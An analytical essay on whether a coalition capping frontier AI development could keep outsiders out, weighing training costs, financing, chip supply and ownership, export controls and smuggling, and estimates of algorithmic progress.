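A sunk cost discourages entry more than an equally large cost that the entrant could recover. An entrant can't recover what it spends on salaries and electricity, but it can sell its chips or rent them out. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* assumes that hardware keeps about 72 percent of its value after a year. If an entrant spent $8 billion on a cluster and $1 billion on staff and power, then gave up after a year and sold the hardware at that value, it would lose about $3.2 billion of its $9 billion.

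xAI, now part of SpaceX and known as SpaceXAI, has shown that an AI developer can earn money from hardware in this way. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of a second data centre to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Forkast's *SpaceXAI ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6 without a model card* reports that renting out GPUs brings in over 95 percent of the company's revenue. The timing helped, because the hourly price of GPUs rose by about 30 percent in 2026, which Epoch AI attributes to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. If those two stopped expanding, the same chips might earn much less.

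Developers can also start by renting a cluster instead of buying one. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. An entrant that could rent 246 million H100-hours at two dollars each would pay $490 million for a run like Grok 4's, instead of $6 to $10 billion for a data centre. The five leading developers probably used less than half of all AI compute at the end of 2025, so there is capacity beyond what they use. Whether an entrant could get enough of it depends partly on chip supply and export controls.

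At frontier scale, though, a rental contract can be almost as binding as a purchase. Anthropic has agreed to pay about $161 billion in rent for chips from Broadcom and at least $114.5 billion to Google, and it can leave those deals only if the other side defaults or seriously breaches them. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters report that about 80 percent of an earlier total of $518 billion was non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. Short contracts exist but usually cost more per hour. An entrant can rent for seven weeks for a fairly small sum, but it may have to commit tens of billions of dollars to guarantee its supply for years.

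Lenders have financed such promises. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, the investors can try to recover their money from the chips. Broadcom, which benefits when more of these chips are used, also agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt.

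That guarantee made the loan cheaper. Investors accepted 5.75 percent interest on the largest guaranteed part and wanted 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee. On a $10 billion loan, the difference would cost a borrower $275 million a year. This is a cost in Stigler's sense if established developers can get guarantees and newcomers can't, but it is small compared with the other costs. The difference in rates also overstates what the guarantee is worth, because the lenders who accepted the lower rate are repaid first. Newcomers may have more trouble finding a lender at any interest rate, since even the investors without a guarantee were lending against payments from a company with billions in revenue. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute, but its evidence comes from a developer already at the frontier.

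### xAI, Mistral and Meta

The history of xAI suggests that a newcomer with enough money can reach the frontier quickly. Musk announced the company in July 2023. According to its own announcements, xAI raised $6 billion in May 2024 and another $6 billion that December, and it built the first 100,000-GPU stage of Colossus in 122 days. It released Grok 4 in July 2025. TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier posting record benchmark scores* (2025) reported that the model scored 44.4 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult academic questions, while the next best model scored 26.9 percent. The article treated Grok 4's perfect score on a mathematics competition as a sign that the questions had leaked into its training data, so its test results may overstate its ability. Even so, xAI was clearly close to the frontier by mid-2025, about two years after it started.

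Few founders besides Musk could raise $12 billion for a company with little revenue, and xAI also drew on experienced researchers from existing developers. Its success shows that an outsider can reach the frontier in about two years despite starting from nothing and needing billions of dollars, but not how many similar attempts would fail.

Mistral, a French developer founded in April 2023 by former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers, had the expertise but much less hardware. In September 2025, it announced that it had raised €1.7 billion in a round led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. It says it trained Mistral Large 3, released that December, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 GPUs, while Colossus had nearly 70 times as many chips. Mistral has stayed behind the frontier, which is consistent with the premise about capital. But it also chose to focus on open-weight models and European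 corporate customers, so its position may partly reflect its goals.

A developer needs more than money to reach the frontier, as Meta's experience shows. At the end of 2025 Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute, more than OpenAI rented, although it used much of its compute to select posts and advertisements. In May 2026 Epoch AI still described Meta as spending heavily to catch up. If even Meta can't catch up immediately by spending, then researchers, methods and management matter too, and an estimate of the capital an entrant needs covers only part of the barrier to entry.

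xAI's later history also separates the cost of reaching the frontier from the cost of staying there. By the end of 2025 it had probably the least compute of the five leading developers, and a few months later it was renting its first big data centre to a competitor. It might have stayed closer to the front if the front had stood still.

### When the frontier stops

Most estimates of the entry cost assume that the leaders keep scaling up. Suppose a frontier run costs $1 billion today and an outsider needs two years to prepare, which is about how long xAI took and how long Epoch AI gives for building a gigawatt-scale data centre. If costs grow 2.4-fold a year, the outsider has to plan for a $5.8 billion run. At 3.5-fold, the figure is $12.3 billion. If the leaders stop scaling up at the start of those two years, it stays at $1 billion, before counting any savings from cheaper chips and methods.

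In this example, between 83 and 92 percent of the cost disappears because the frontier no longer moves, so a coalition that stopped would remove most of the cost barrier it relies on. A slowdown would remove less of it. If frontier costs still grew by half each year, the outsider would need $2.25 billion. Members could also keep some of their advantage by continuing research the cap allowed, but that would help them mainly after the restraint ended.

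Investors would have reasons to fund an outsider, since the market is large and they would know how good its model had to be. By August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $105 billion, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026). An outsider that won 3 percent of this revenue would take in about $3.2 billion a year. If it kept 66 cents of each dollar after serving and selling costs, as Anthropic did in early 2026, it could repay $5 billion of sunk research costs in about two and a half years.

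But prices would probably fall, because coalition members could afford to cut them. If prices halved while the cost of serving customers stayed the same, the outsider would keep about $0.8 billion a year, and repayment would take more than six years. Few investors would count on a cap lasting that long, especially since the outsider's costs might well be higher than Anthropic's.

The members could also end their restraint at any time. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion of it. An outsider that had just caught up might see a competitor with that much cash resume development. A government could also extend the restraint to the outsider, and might be most tempted to do so as the outsider approached the cap. Either event could ruin an investment that looked safe when the frontier stopped advancing.

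The effect on lending is harder to guess. If the leading developers bought fewer chips, the resale value of an outsider's chips might fall, and a loan secured on them would become riskier. But a chip supplier that had lost its largest customers would have more reason to help an outsider borrow, and might offer the kind of guarantee that Broadcom gave for Anthropic's debt. Google also guarantees part of Anthropic's expansion, but as a frontier developer it would have little reason to help an outsider undermine an agreement that Google had joined.

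Investors may also be paying mainly for capabilities that don't exist yet. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company's core business plan depends on AI systems that improve themselves. A cap would prevent members from building such systems, and their investors might move to an outsider that still promised to build them or leave the industry. No pause has lasted long enough to show which they would do.

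A holdout might not need new investors. Anthropic rents Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI, and from early 2027 either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. If SpaceXAI took back Colossus 1, which has computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s, it could repeat a final training run the size of Grok 4's in about five weeks.

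## Who controls advanced chips

An outsider that has raised ten billion dollars still has to find somebody who will sell or rent it the chips. Chipmakers can't raise output quickly, even for a high bid, so in the short run one buyer's extra chips come out of another buyer's order, and the outsider has to outbid an existing customer or wait. The argument's premise is that few companies make chips and few own them, but this protects restraint only if those companies also have a reason to turn outsiders away.

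### The queue

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* still described demand as outstripping supply, even though the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A newcomer needs only a small part of that supply. If Grok 4's final run took 246 million H100-hours, about 100,000 H100s could repeat it in 100 days. That is about 5 percent of what Broadcom alone shipped in the third quarter of 2026, when it delivered two million H100s' worth of TPUs, the AI chips it produces with Google. A run five times as large would need about a quarter of that shipment. The world makes enough chips for another frontier-sized cluster, but other customers have already ordered them.

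After delivery, chips can take weeks or months to install, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, and they need a building with enough electricity. xAI built the first stage of Colossus quickly partly because it moved into an existing factory and ran gas turbines until the grid could supply more power. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and a chip factory takes longer. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024.

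An outsider that rents chips in a working data centre avoids nearly all of these delays and might start training within weeks. How long the chip barrier delays outsiders therefore depends heavily on whether anyone with working chips is willing to rent them out.

### From lithography machine to finished chip

Several specialised companies contribute to each AI chip. Designers such as Nvidia plan the circuits but usually own no factories. A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, uses lithography machines to print the circuits onto silicon. The finest patterns need machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. A packaging plant then joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor in use.

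| Step | Main suppliers | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | One supplier |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC, Samsung | About 90% and 10% of contract production at 10 nanometres and below (2020) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Three companies make nearly all of it |
| Packaging | Mainly TSMC | Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan (2026) |
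| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | Nvidia had over 90% of data-centre GPUs by about 2023; Google's TPUs made up about a fifth of all AI computing power at the end of 2025 |

The figures for lithography, fabrication and Nvidia come from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, and some are now several years old. The fact about packaging comes from *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* by the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026), who explains that it lets Epoch AI trace chips through customs records.

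Chip design is less concentrated than Nvidia's 90 percent share of GPUs suggests, because that figure excludes Google's TPUs. But Google still relies on TSMC to make them. A rich outsider that designed its own chip could also avoid waiting for Nvidia, but it would have to wait for TSMC instead and get memory from the same three companies as everyone else.

The scarcest step limits the output of the whole chain. For example, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because high-bandwidth memory is in short supply. New suppliers are slow to appear, since EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. However, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* mentions a view that other machines could make high-end chips, though much less efficiently.

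There is strong evidence that few firms make advanced chips, but that doesn't mean outsiders can't buy them. A monopolist normally profits from having more customers, and neither ASML nor TSMC competes with frontier AI developers. Concentration gives a few companies the power to cut off a buyer, but it doesn't give them a motive to do so. It also means governments have only a few companies to regulate.

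### Who owns the chips

Five American companies own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) covers the leading AI chips sold up to the end of 2025 and measures them in H100-equivalents, which convert each chip's peak speed into a number of H100s. Peak speed doesn't reflect differences in memory and networking, so the comparison between chip types is rough. Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million. Together they owned 71 percent of the total, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

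These figures count chips by owner, and the owner is often not the user. When OpenAI trains a model on Microsoft's chips, Epoch counts them as Microsoft's. Because OpenAI and Anthropic rent their chips, they would bring almost none of their own into a coalition. If the five big owners also joined, or if a law bound them, the coalition would control most of the world's chips and could refuse to rent them to outsiders. The chip barrier may therefore depend more on whether the cloud companies take part than on whether one more developer does.

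The rental market to close off is large. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a rough estimate that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are commercially available to rent. Customers already use most of these chips, so an outsider would have to displace some of those customers. Still, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would be only about 1 percent of the market.

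The figures for countries vary more, because the sources count different things.

| Source | What it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Performance of the supercomputers in a dataset, early 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* | Computing power that companies own, end of 2025, without smuggled chips | – | just over 5% |
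| *Geopolitics of AI* | Computing power by destination since 2022, including chips China makes itself | 72% | about 10% |

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) is the oldest of these and covers only the machines its researchers could identify. Smuggling explains part of the difference between Epoch's two estimates for China. Smuggled chips made up about 3 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and adding them to the 5 percent that Chinese companies owned legally gives about 8 percent. The estimates also differ in scope, since Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* covers a longer period and tracks where chips ended up rather than who owns them.

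The American share of new computing power is still rising. It was between 60 and 63 percent in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI figures in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter. China received 18 percent of the chips but less than 10 percent of the computing power, because many of its chips were slower models.

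A small share of the stock can be enough to exceed a cap. Five percent of 20 million H100-equivalents is one million, enough for ten clusters that could each repeat Grok 4's training run in 100 days. Many companies share those chips and need them for their customers, so no single Chinese developer could collect them all. But a government determined to do one large run could probably find enough chips in the existing stock. National shares help predict who will lead if everyone keeps scaling up, but they are less useful for predicting whether anyone can reach a fixed level of compute.

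### What makes compute governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which Girish Sastry and 18 co-authors published in February 2024, is the standard case for regulating AI through its hardware. It names four properties that make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models:

- Compute is detectable, because large-scale training needs big buildings and a great deal of power.
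- It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it.
- It is quantifiable, because people can count chips and measure their speed.
- Its supply is concentrated.

Two developers can't use the same computing power at the same time, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, and any number of people can use it at once.

The paper's proposals mostly concern governments. The four properties are much less useful to a voluntary coalition of developers, which has no legal powers.

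The chip supply chain is concentrated without any government action, but data centres are only partly detectable without it. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres with a capacity above 100 megawatts existed in 2023, few enough for a coalition of competing companies to watch with commercial satellite pictures. But an operator could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, though nobody has yet demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer. Satellite pictures also don't show whose model is being trained in a data centre. To find out, the coalition would need the operator's records, which it can't demand as a government can.

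Owners can easily count their own chips, but it is much harder for anyone else to count them. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April its researchers corrected an error that had inflated their estimate of the world's stock by about one million H100-equivalents, around 5 percent of the total. The error was ten times the number of chips an outsider would need for the 100-day run. Careful analysts working from sales figures and company accounts can therefore estimate the world's stock fairly well and still miss a cluster large enough to break a cap. An international chip registry, which Sastry and colleagues discuss, would help, but it would depend on owners reporting honestly and somebody checking their reports.

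The most important property of advanced chips here is that whoever sells or holds them can deny them to others. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia put Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, on a no-sale list after meeting obstacles when it tried to inspect some shipments. But US authorities were investigating Megaspeed, which gave Nvidia a strong reason to act. Nvidia has no such reason to refuse a developer that is merely unwilling to slow down. A pact among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would not oblige chipmakers to turn anyone away, and if the members pressed their suppliers to do so, competition authorities might treat that as an illegal boycott.

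Without government action, a coalition would know roughly where the chips are but could do little to control who gets them. Governments can do more, and the record of American export controls on China is the best evidence of how much more.

### Smuggling

The United States has restricted exports of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China since 2022, but smugglers still bring them in. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with 90 percent confidence that the number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an estimate of what went undetected. The median is about a third of China's total compute and about as much as xAI had at the time.

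Trade statistics also support this. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports, according to *Geopolitics of AI*. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS considered those data patchy and probably unreliable.

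About a sixth of Epoch's median would be enough to repeat Grok 4's run in 100 days, but gathering that many chips in one place would be difficult. The server sellers that CNAS found had about 1,200 GPUs each on average, so a developer would have to buy from more than 80 of them. Smuggling on this scale seems better suited to supplying many medium-sized users than to building a frontier cluster, unless a large company or a state organises it. Smuggled chips do sometimes reach serious developers. The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* (2026) repeats a report in The Information that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, used thousands of chips dismantled abroad and brought into China.

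Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged the problem to a Senate committee on 3 December 2026. Nvidia sells to computer makers, who sell to data centres and cloud companies, and he said the leak was at "our customers' customers' customer". He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any chips. Days earlier, the company had promised to require some data centres outside the United States to use a tool that verifies where their chips are. Such tools could make exclusion much more reliable, but Nvidia adopted this one under pressure from Congress and prosecutors.

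### Permitted purchases and foreign data centres

Chinese developers can also get American chips lawfully, and the lawful routes are probably larger than smuggling. US chipmakers have won approval to sell about 880,000 less advanced chips to Chinese buyers, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). The chips include Nvidia's H200, which has about the same raw computing power as the H100. If most of the approved chips are H200s and the sales go through, they would add more compute than Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025.

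Chinese companies may get even more computing power by renting chips abroad. American export controls long restricted where chips could go but did little to restrict who used them, so a customer in Shenzhen could lawfully use Nvidia chips in Malaysia remotely. Chinese technology companies lease about 65 percent of the data-centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian trade report, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that Chinese users had remote access to the equivalent of about one million H100s in 2026 and would have 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

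That forecast predates a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, announced in mid-November in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The bureau now requires a licence for covered chips in any data centre worldwide that gives a company with headquarters or a parent in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). With that much computing power, a developer would need about 37 years to repeat Grok 4's training run. The rule also requires foreign operators to get permission before they start renting already installed chips to a Chinese developer, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

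It is too early to know how well this works. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. The Standard reports that the new restrictions have largely cut off Chinese developers' access to newer chips, but it also quotes a Shanghai investor who describes the industry as worried but not yet depressed. The rule may also be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise that export rules didn't cover providing computing capacity as a service, and that the bureau had backed a bill that would give it the power to regulate this.

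American policy on chips for China has changed direction repeatedly. The US government tightened controls on Nvidia's H20 in 2025, which halted official exports, then allowed sales of the faster H200 in January 2026 and restricted remote access that November. It also rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, an earlier worldwide licensing scheme that it had never enforced. A coalition that counted on these controls during a three-year slowdown would be relying on a policy that has rarely gone a year without changing.

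The controls also treat customers differently depending on their country, to preserve an American lead. An American, Canadian or French developer that ignored the restraint could rent chips in most places without trouble. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that even the new licence requirement for five countries with a high risk of diversion, such as Malaysia and Thailand, has an exclusion for qualifying American companies. To protect the restraint itself, governments would have to deny chips to developers because of what they planned to train, and no existing export rule does that.

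### Training across many small sites

Developers might also get round the barrier by spreading a training run over many small data centres. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that this could make compute harder to detect. Normally, the chips in a run share their adjustments to the model after every step, which requires much faster connections than ordinary internet links. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers published DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes.

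Runs of this kind are still small. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word in the training data. The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 across three continents in late 2024, with 10 billion parameters and one trillion tokens, or about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Covenant-72B followed in 2026 with 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens, or nearly 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Its developers called it the largest run of its type, but Grok 4 used about a thousand times as much compute.

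Training compute grew about eightfold from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, in under a year and a half. At that pace, a decentralized training run would reach the scale of Grok 4 in another four or five years. Two data points are a poor basis for a forecast, and volunteers and small companies may not have enough chips to sustain that growth. But a cap that lasted that long would give them a fixed scale to catch up to.

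Spreading a training run across several sites also doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs. A developer that kept each site at 750 H100s, the limit in the American rule, would need about 137 sites to repeat Grok 4's run in 100 days. The rule counts linked data centres that share workloads as one. An operator might conceal the link, but somebody would still have to acquire about 100,000 chips. A rich outsider is more likely to connect five or ten large data centres, which makes it easier to find enough power but leaves each site about as visible as before. Decentralised training therefore weakens inspection more than it weakens the premise that chips are scarce.

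### If the leaders buy fewer chips

Restraint could itself help outsiders get chips sooner, if coalition members ordered fewer and the chipmakers looked for other buyers. Nvidia already has many other buyers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* attributes only about half of Nvidia's revenue from flagship AI chips in 2023 to 2025 to the five big cloud and internet companies. Huang has also argued that shutting American chipmakers out of China strengthens their Chinese competitors. He may be right, but he has an obvious commercial interest in selling there.

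The compute released by a cap could be large compared with what one outsider needs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational compute at the end of 2025. If a cap let OpenAI give up half of its research and training compute, or about a quarter of its total of 1.7 million H100-equivalents, it would release about 425,000 H100-equivalents. That would be enough for four outsiders to each build a 100,000-chip cluster. The effect would grow if the leading developers used a larger share of the world's compute, as Epoch expects they may.

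However, members might not release that many chips. A developer as short of chips as Anthropic could move them from research to serving customers, and its long contracts would leave it with much of the capacity anyway. Members could even hold on to spare chips to keep them from competitors, although that would be expensive. A short pause would probably free very few chips, but a long cap could free many more as contracts ran out and members stopped placing new orders.

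Which chips the members give up also matters. Google could keep its own TPUs from outsiders if it joined the coalition, because it controls their design and runs the cloud that rents them out. Nvidia trains some models but earns its money from selling chips, so it would have a strong incentive to find new customers for the chips the coalition stopped buying.

If American developers slowed down, US export rules could make it easier for Nvidia to find buyers in China. According to ServerNews, exporters of Nvidia's H200 have to show that their sales to China don't come at the expense of American buyers. That is hard to show while American developers want every chip they can get, but it would be easy if they cut their orders. Unless Washington changed the condition, a purely American coalition would therefore make it easier for its main foreign competitors to buy chips.

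## How falling training costs shrink the barrier

The need for large budgets and scarce chips keeps most outsiders away from the frontier today, but the price of reaching any fixed level of capability keeps falling. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to label 93 percent of the pictures in a standard test correctly cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. The leaders normally stay ahead because they benefit from these savings too, but a coalition that holds back gives up much of that benefit.

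### Access and performance

Pilz and colleagues describe training as two conversions. Money buys computing operations at a rate that depends on hardware prices. Training then turns those operations into performance at a rate that depends on algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. In symbols,

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the investment in dollars, f_h gives the number of operations it buys, and f_a gives the performance of a model trained with that many operations. Both functions rise over time as chips get cheaper and methods improve.

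Any such improvement lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). It also lets a given budget buy a better model (the performance effect), which helps the richest developers as much as anyone. To show how the effects combine, Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget. At first none of them can train a model with some ability X. As improvements accumulate, the large investor becomes able to, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the large investor has moved on to abilities that the others still can't afford, so it keeps its lead even as older capabilities spread.

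In practice the leaders have done better than that, because they have also raised their spending faster than others and kept many of their discoveries secret. But their lead shrinks if performance nears a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s. After that, even a huge budget brought hardly any improvement, while everybody else caught up.

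A cap on capability puts the leaders in the same position. It cancels their performance effect for as long as they obey it but doesn't change the outsiders' access effect. Every improvement in chips or methods then brings outsiders closer to the frontier, while the leaders can use it only to make permitted models cheaper. An agreed cap is also worse for the leaders than a technical ceiling in one respect, because outsiders can go past the cap. Pilz and colleagues expect a long coordinated pause to erode in this way. They think preventing this might require global coordination and strict oversight of computing, and that even these measures might fail.

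### The catch-up formula

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year, so it counts better methods as if they were extra chips. Suppose the frontier has stopped at G times the effective compute that an outsider can put into a model, and the outsider's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year. After T years it has grown by a factor of g^T, and the outsider catches up when this equals G. Taking logarithms gives

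T = ln(G) / ln(g)

For a tenfold gap, T is about 2.1 years if g is 3, 1.3 years if g is 6, and 0.6 years (about seven months) if g is 60.

The time needed to catch up grows with the logarithm of the gap, so a hundredfold gap takes only twice as long to close as a tenfold one. If the roughly 16-fold American advantage in total compute also held for single training runs, Chinese developers would need about 2.5 years to catch up at g = 3 and 1.5 years at g = 6.

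The growth factor g is the product of the gains from better methods, cheaper chips and higher spending. The table shows how many years an outsider would need to close a tenfold gap at four possible rates of algorithmic progress, if a dollar keeps buying 49 percent more chip performance each year.

| Outsider's yearly growth | Methods improve 3-fold | 6-fold | 16-fold | 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
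| Same number of operations | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Same spending, cheaper chips | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Spending doubles each year | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Extra spending makes the most difference when methods improve slowly. In the first column, an outsider that doubles its budget each year and benefits from cheaper chips halves its catch-up time, but in the last column it saves less than two months. An outsider that could suddenly spend ten times as much, and get the chips, would close the whole gap without any improvement in methods.

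The shortest times in the table are too short, because an outsider still has to train the final model after learning the methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) allows about three months for such a run. The formula also assumes that an outsider can use every new method as soon as somebody invents it, and that the rate of invention stays the same after the leaders stop.

### Three estimates of algorithmic progress

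Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured how well each model predicted the next piece of text in standard collections of English writing. They started with a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and the amount of training data. They let the effective value of both quantities grow exponentially with the calendar year, and looked for the growth rates that best matched the measured errors.

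The best fit implied that the compute needed to reach a given level of error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The figure is now mainly of historical interest, because it covers only the period up to 2023 and only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out later stages, such as training a model to reason step by step. Other estimates are close, though. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists a guess by Amodei of a factor of about 4 a year and an estimate of about 3 from the prices of open models.

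Epoch AI's newer estimate is higher and much less certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. To separate better methods from extra compute, the paper estimated how much capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same. It based this estimate on three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had trained several sizes within each generation in the same way. It then subtracted the contribution of compute and attributed the remaining improvement to methods.

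Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 6 each year, with a full range of 1 to 50. The first two Llama generations gave factors of 5 and 4, but Llama 3.1 gave 20, and they couldn't explain the difference. Under the catch-up formula, an outsider with a tenfold gap and no extra operations would catch up in seven months if the factor were 50, and never if it were 1. A second calculation, based on the models with the most efficient methods at each date, gave a factor of 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

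The same scale can be used for a check that doesn't require knowing the gap in compute. The capability of frontier models rose by about 0.55 units a year. With training compute held constant, better methods alone would have added about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. Chinese developers have been seven months behind the frontier on average, or about 0.32 units. If the frontier stopped and a developer that far behind kept improving as fast as the frontier used to, it would catch up in seven months. With better methods alone, it would need about 13 months, or anywhere from eight months to a little over three years across the range.

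The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025 by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. It distinguishes progress at the frontier from catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. The author estimated catch-up progress separately at different levels of capability, and the median was a 16-fold fall in compute per year, well below the 60 in the title. For the following year the author expected a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200.

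One commenter on the full post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, disputed this. The commenter accepted a factor of 16 to 26 as a reasonable, perhaps slightly high, measure of how fast the cost of a given test score falls, but thought it overstated catch-up progress. Developers may tune newer models more closely to popular tests, and test questions leak into training data over time. Newer models are also more likely to reason at length before answering, which uses more compute each time they run. The last objection is debatable, since teaching a model to reason is arguably an improvement in method like any other.

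| Estimate | Measured by | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Error in predicting text, pre-training only | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability of frontier models across 38 tests | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI, 2025 | Compute needed to reach levels already attained | 16 (median) | 2 to 200 (forecast, centred on 20) |

The estimates disagree largely because they measure different things. A model can get much better at mathematics through later training without predicting ordinary text any better, so the 2024 method would miss that gain. Ho, Denain and colleagues also left out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of stronger ones, although an outsider could use distillation to catch up. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a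 factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better training data, in which case an outsider that had read every published paper might still lack the data it needed.

A coalition should care most about catch-up progress, because outsiders only have to reach a level that somebody has already reached. The higher figures are therefore worth taking seriously, even though the tests probably inflate them. At a factor of 3 to 20 a year, an outsider would close a tenfold gap in about nine months to two years, and present evidence doesn't narrow this range much.

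### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek is the best-known example of what an outsider can do with little compute. It released the language model V3 in December 2024 and reported that the final training run took about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $5.6 million at two dollars an hour. A month later it released R1, made by training V3 further to reason step by step. It later reported that this extra stage cost only $294,000. Share prices of American technology companies fell sharply after R1 came out.

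The figure for V3 is plausible. Epoch AI estimates that R1, including the V3 model it was built on, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. At 35 percent utilisation and two dollars per chip-hour, a run of that size would cost $6.4 million.

But DeepSeek's figure is the rental price of one successful run and, as the company said, excludes earlier research and experiments. If DeepSeek, like OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent four to ten times as much on R&D compute as on final runs, the total for V3 would be roughly $25 to $60 million before salaries. An entrant would also need a cluster and people who knew how to use it. Epoch AI thinks many of the claims that R1 was extremely cheap are overstated.

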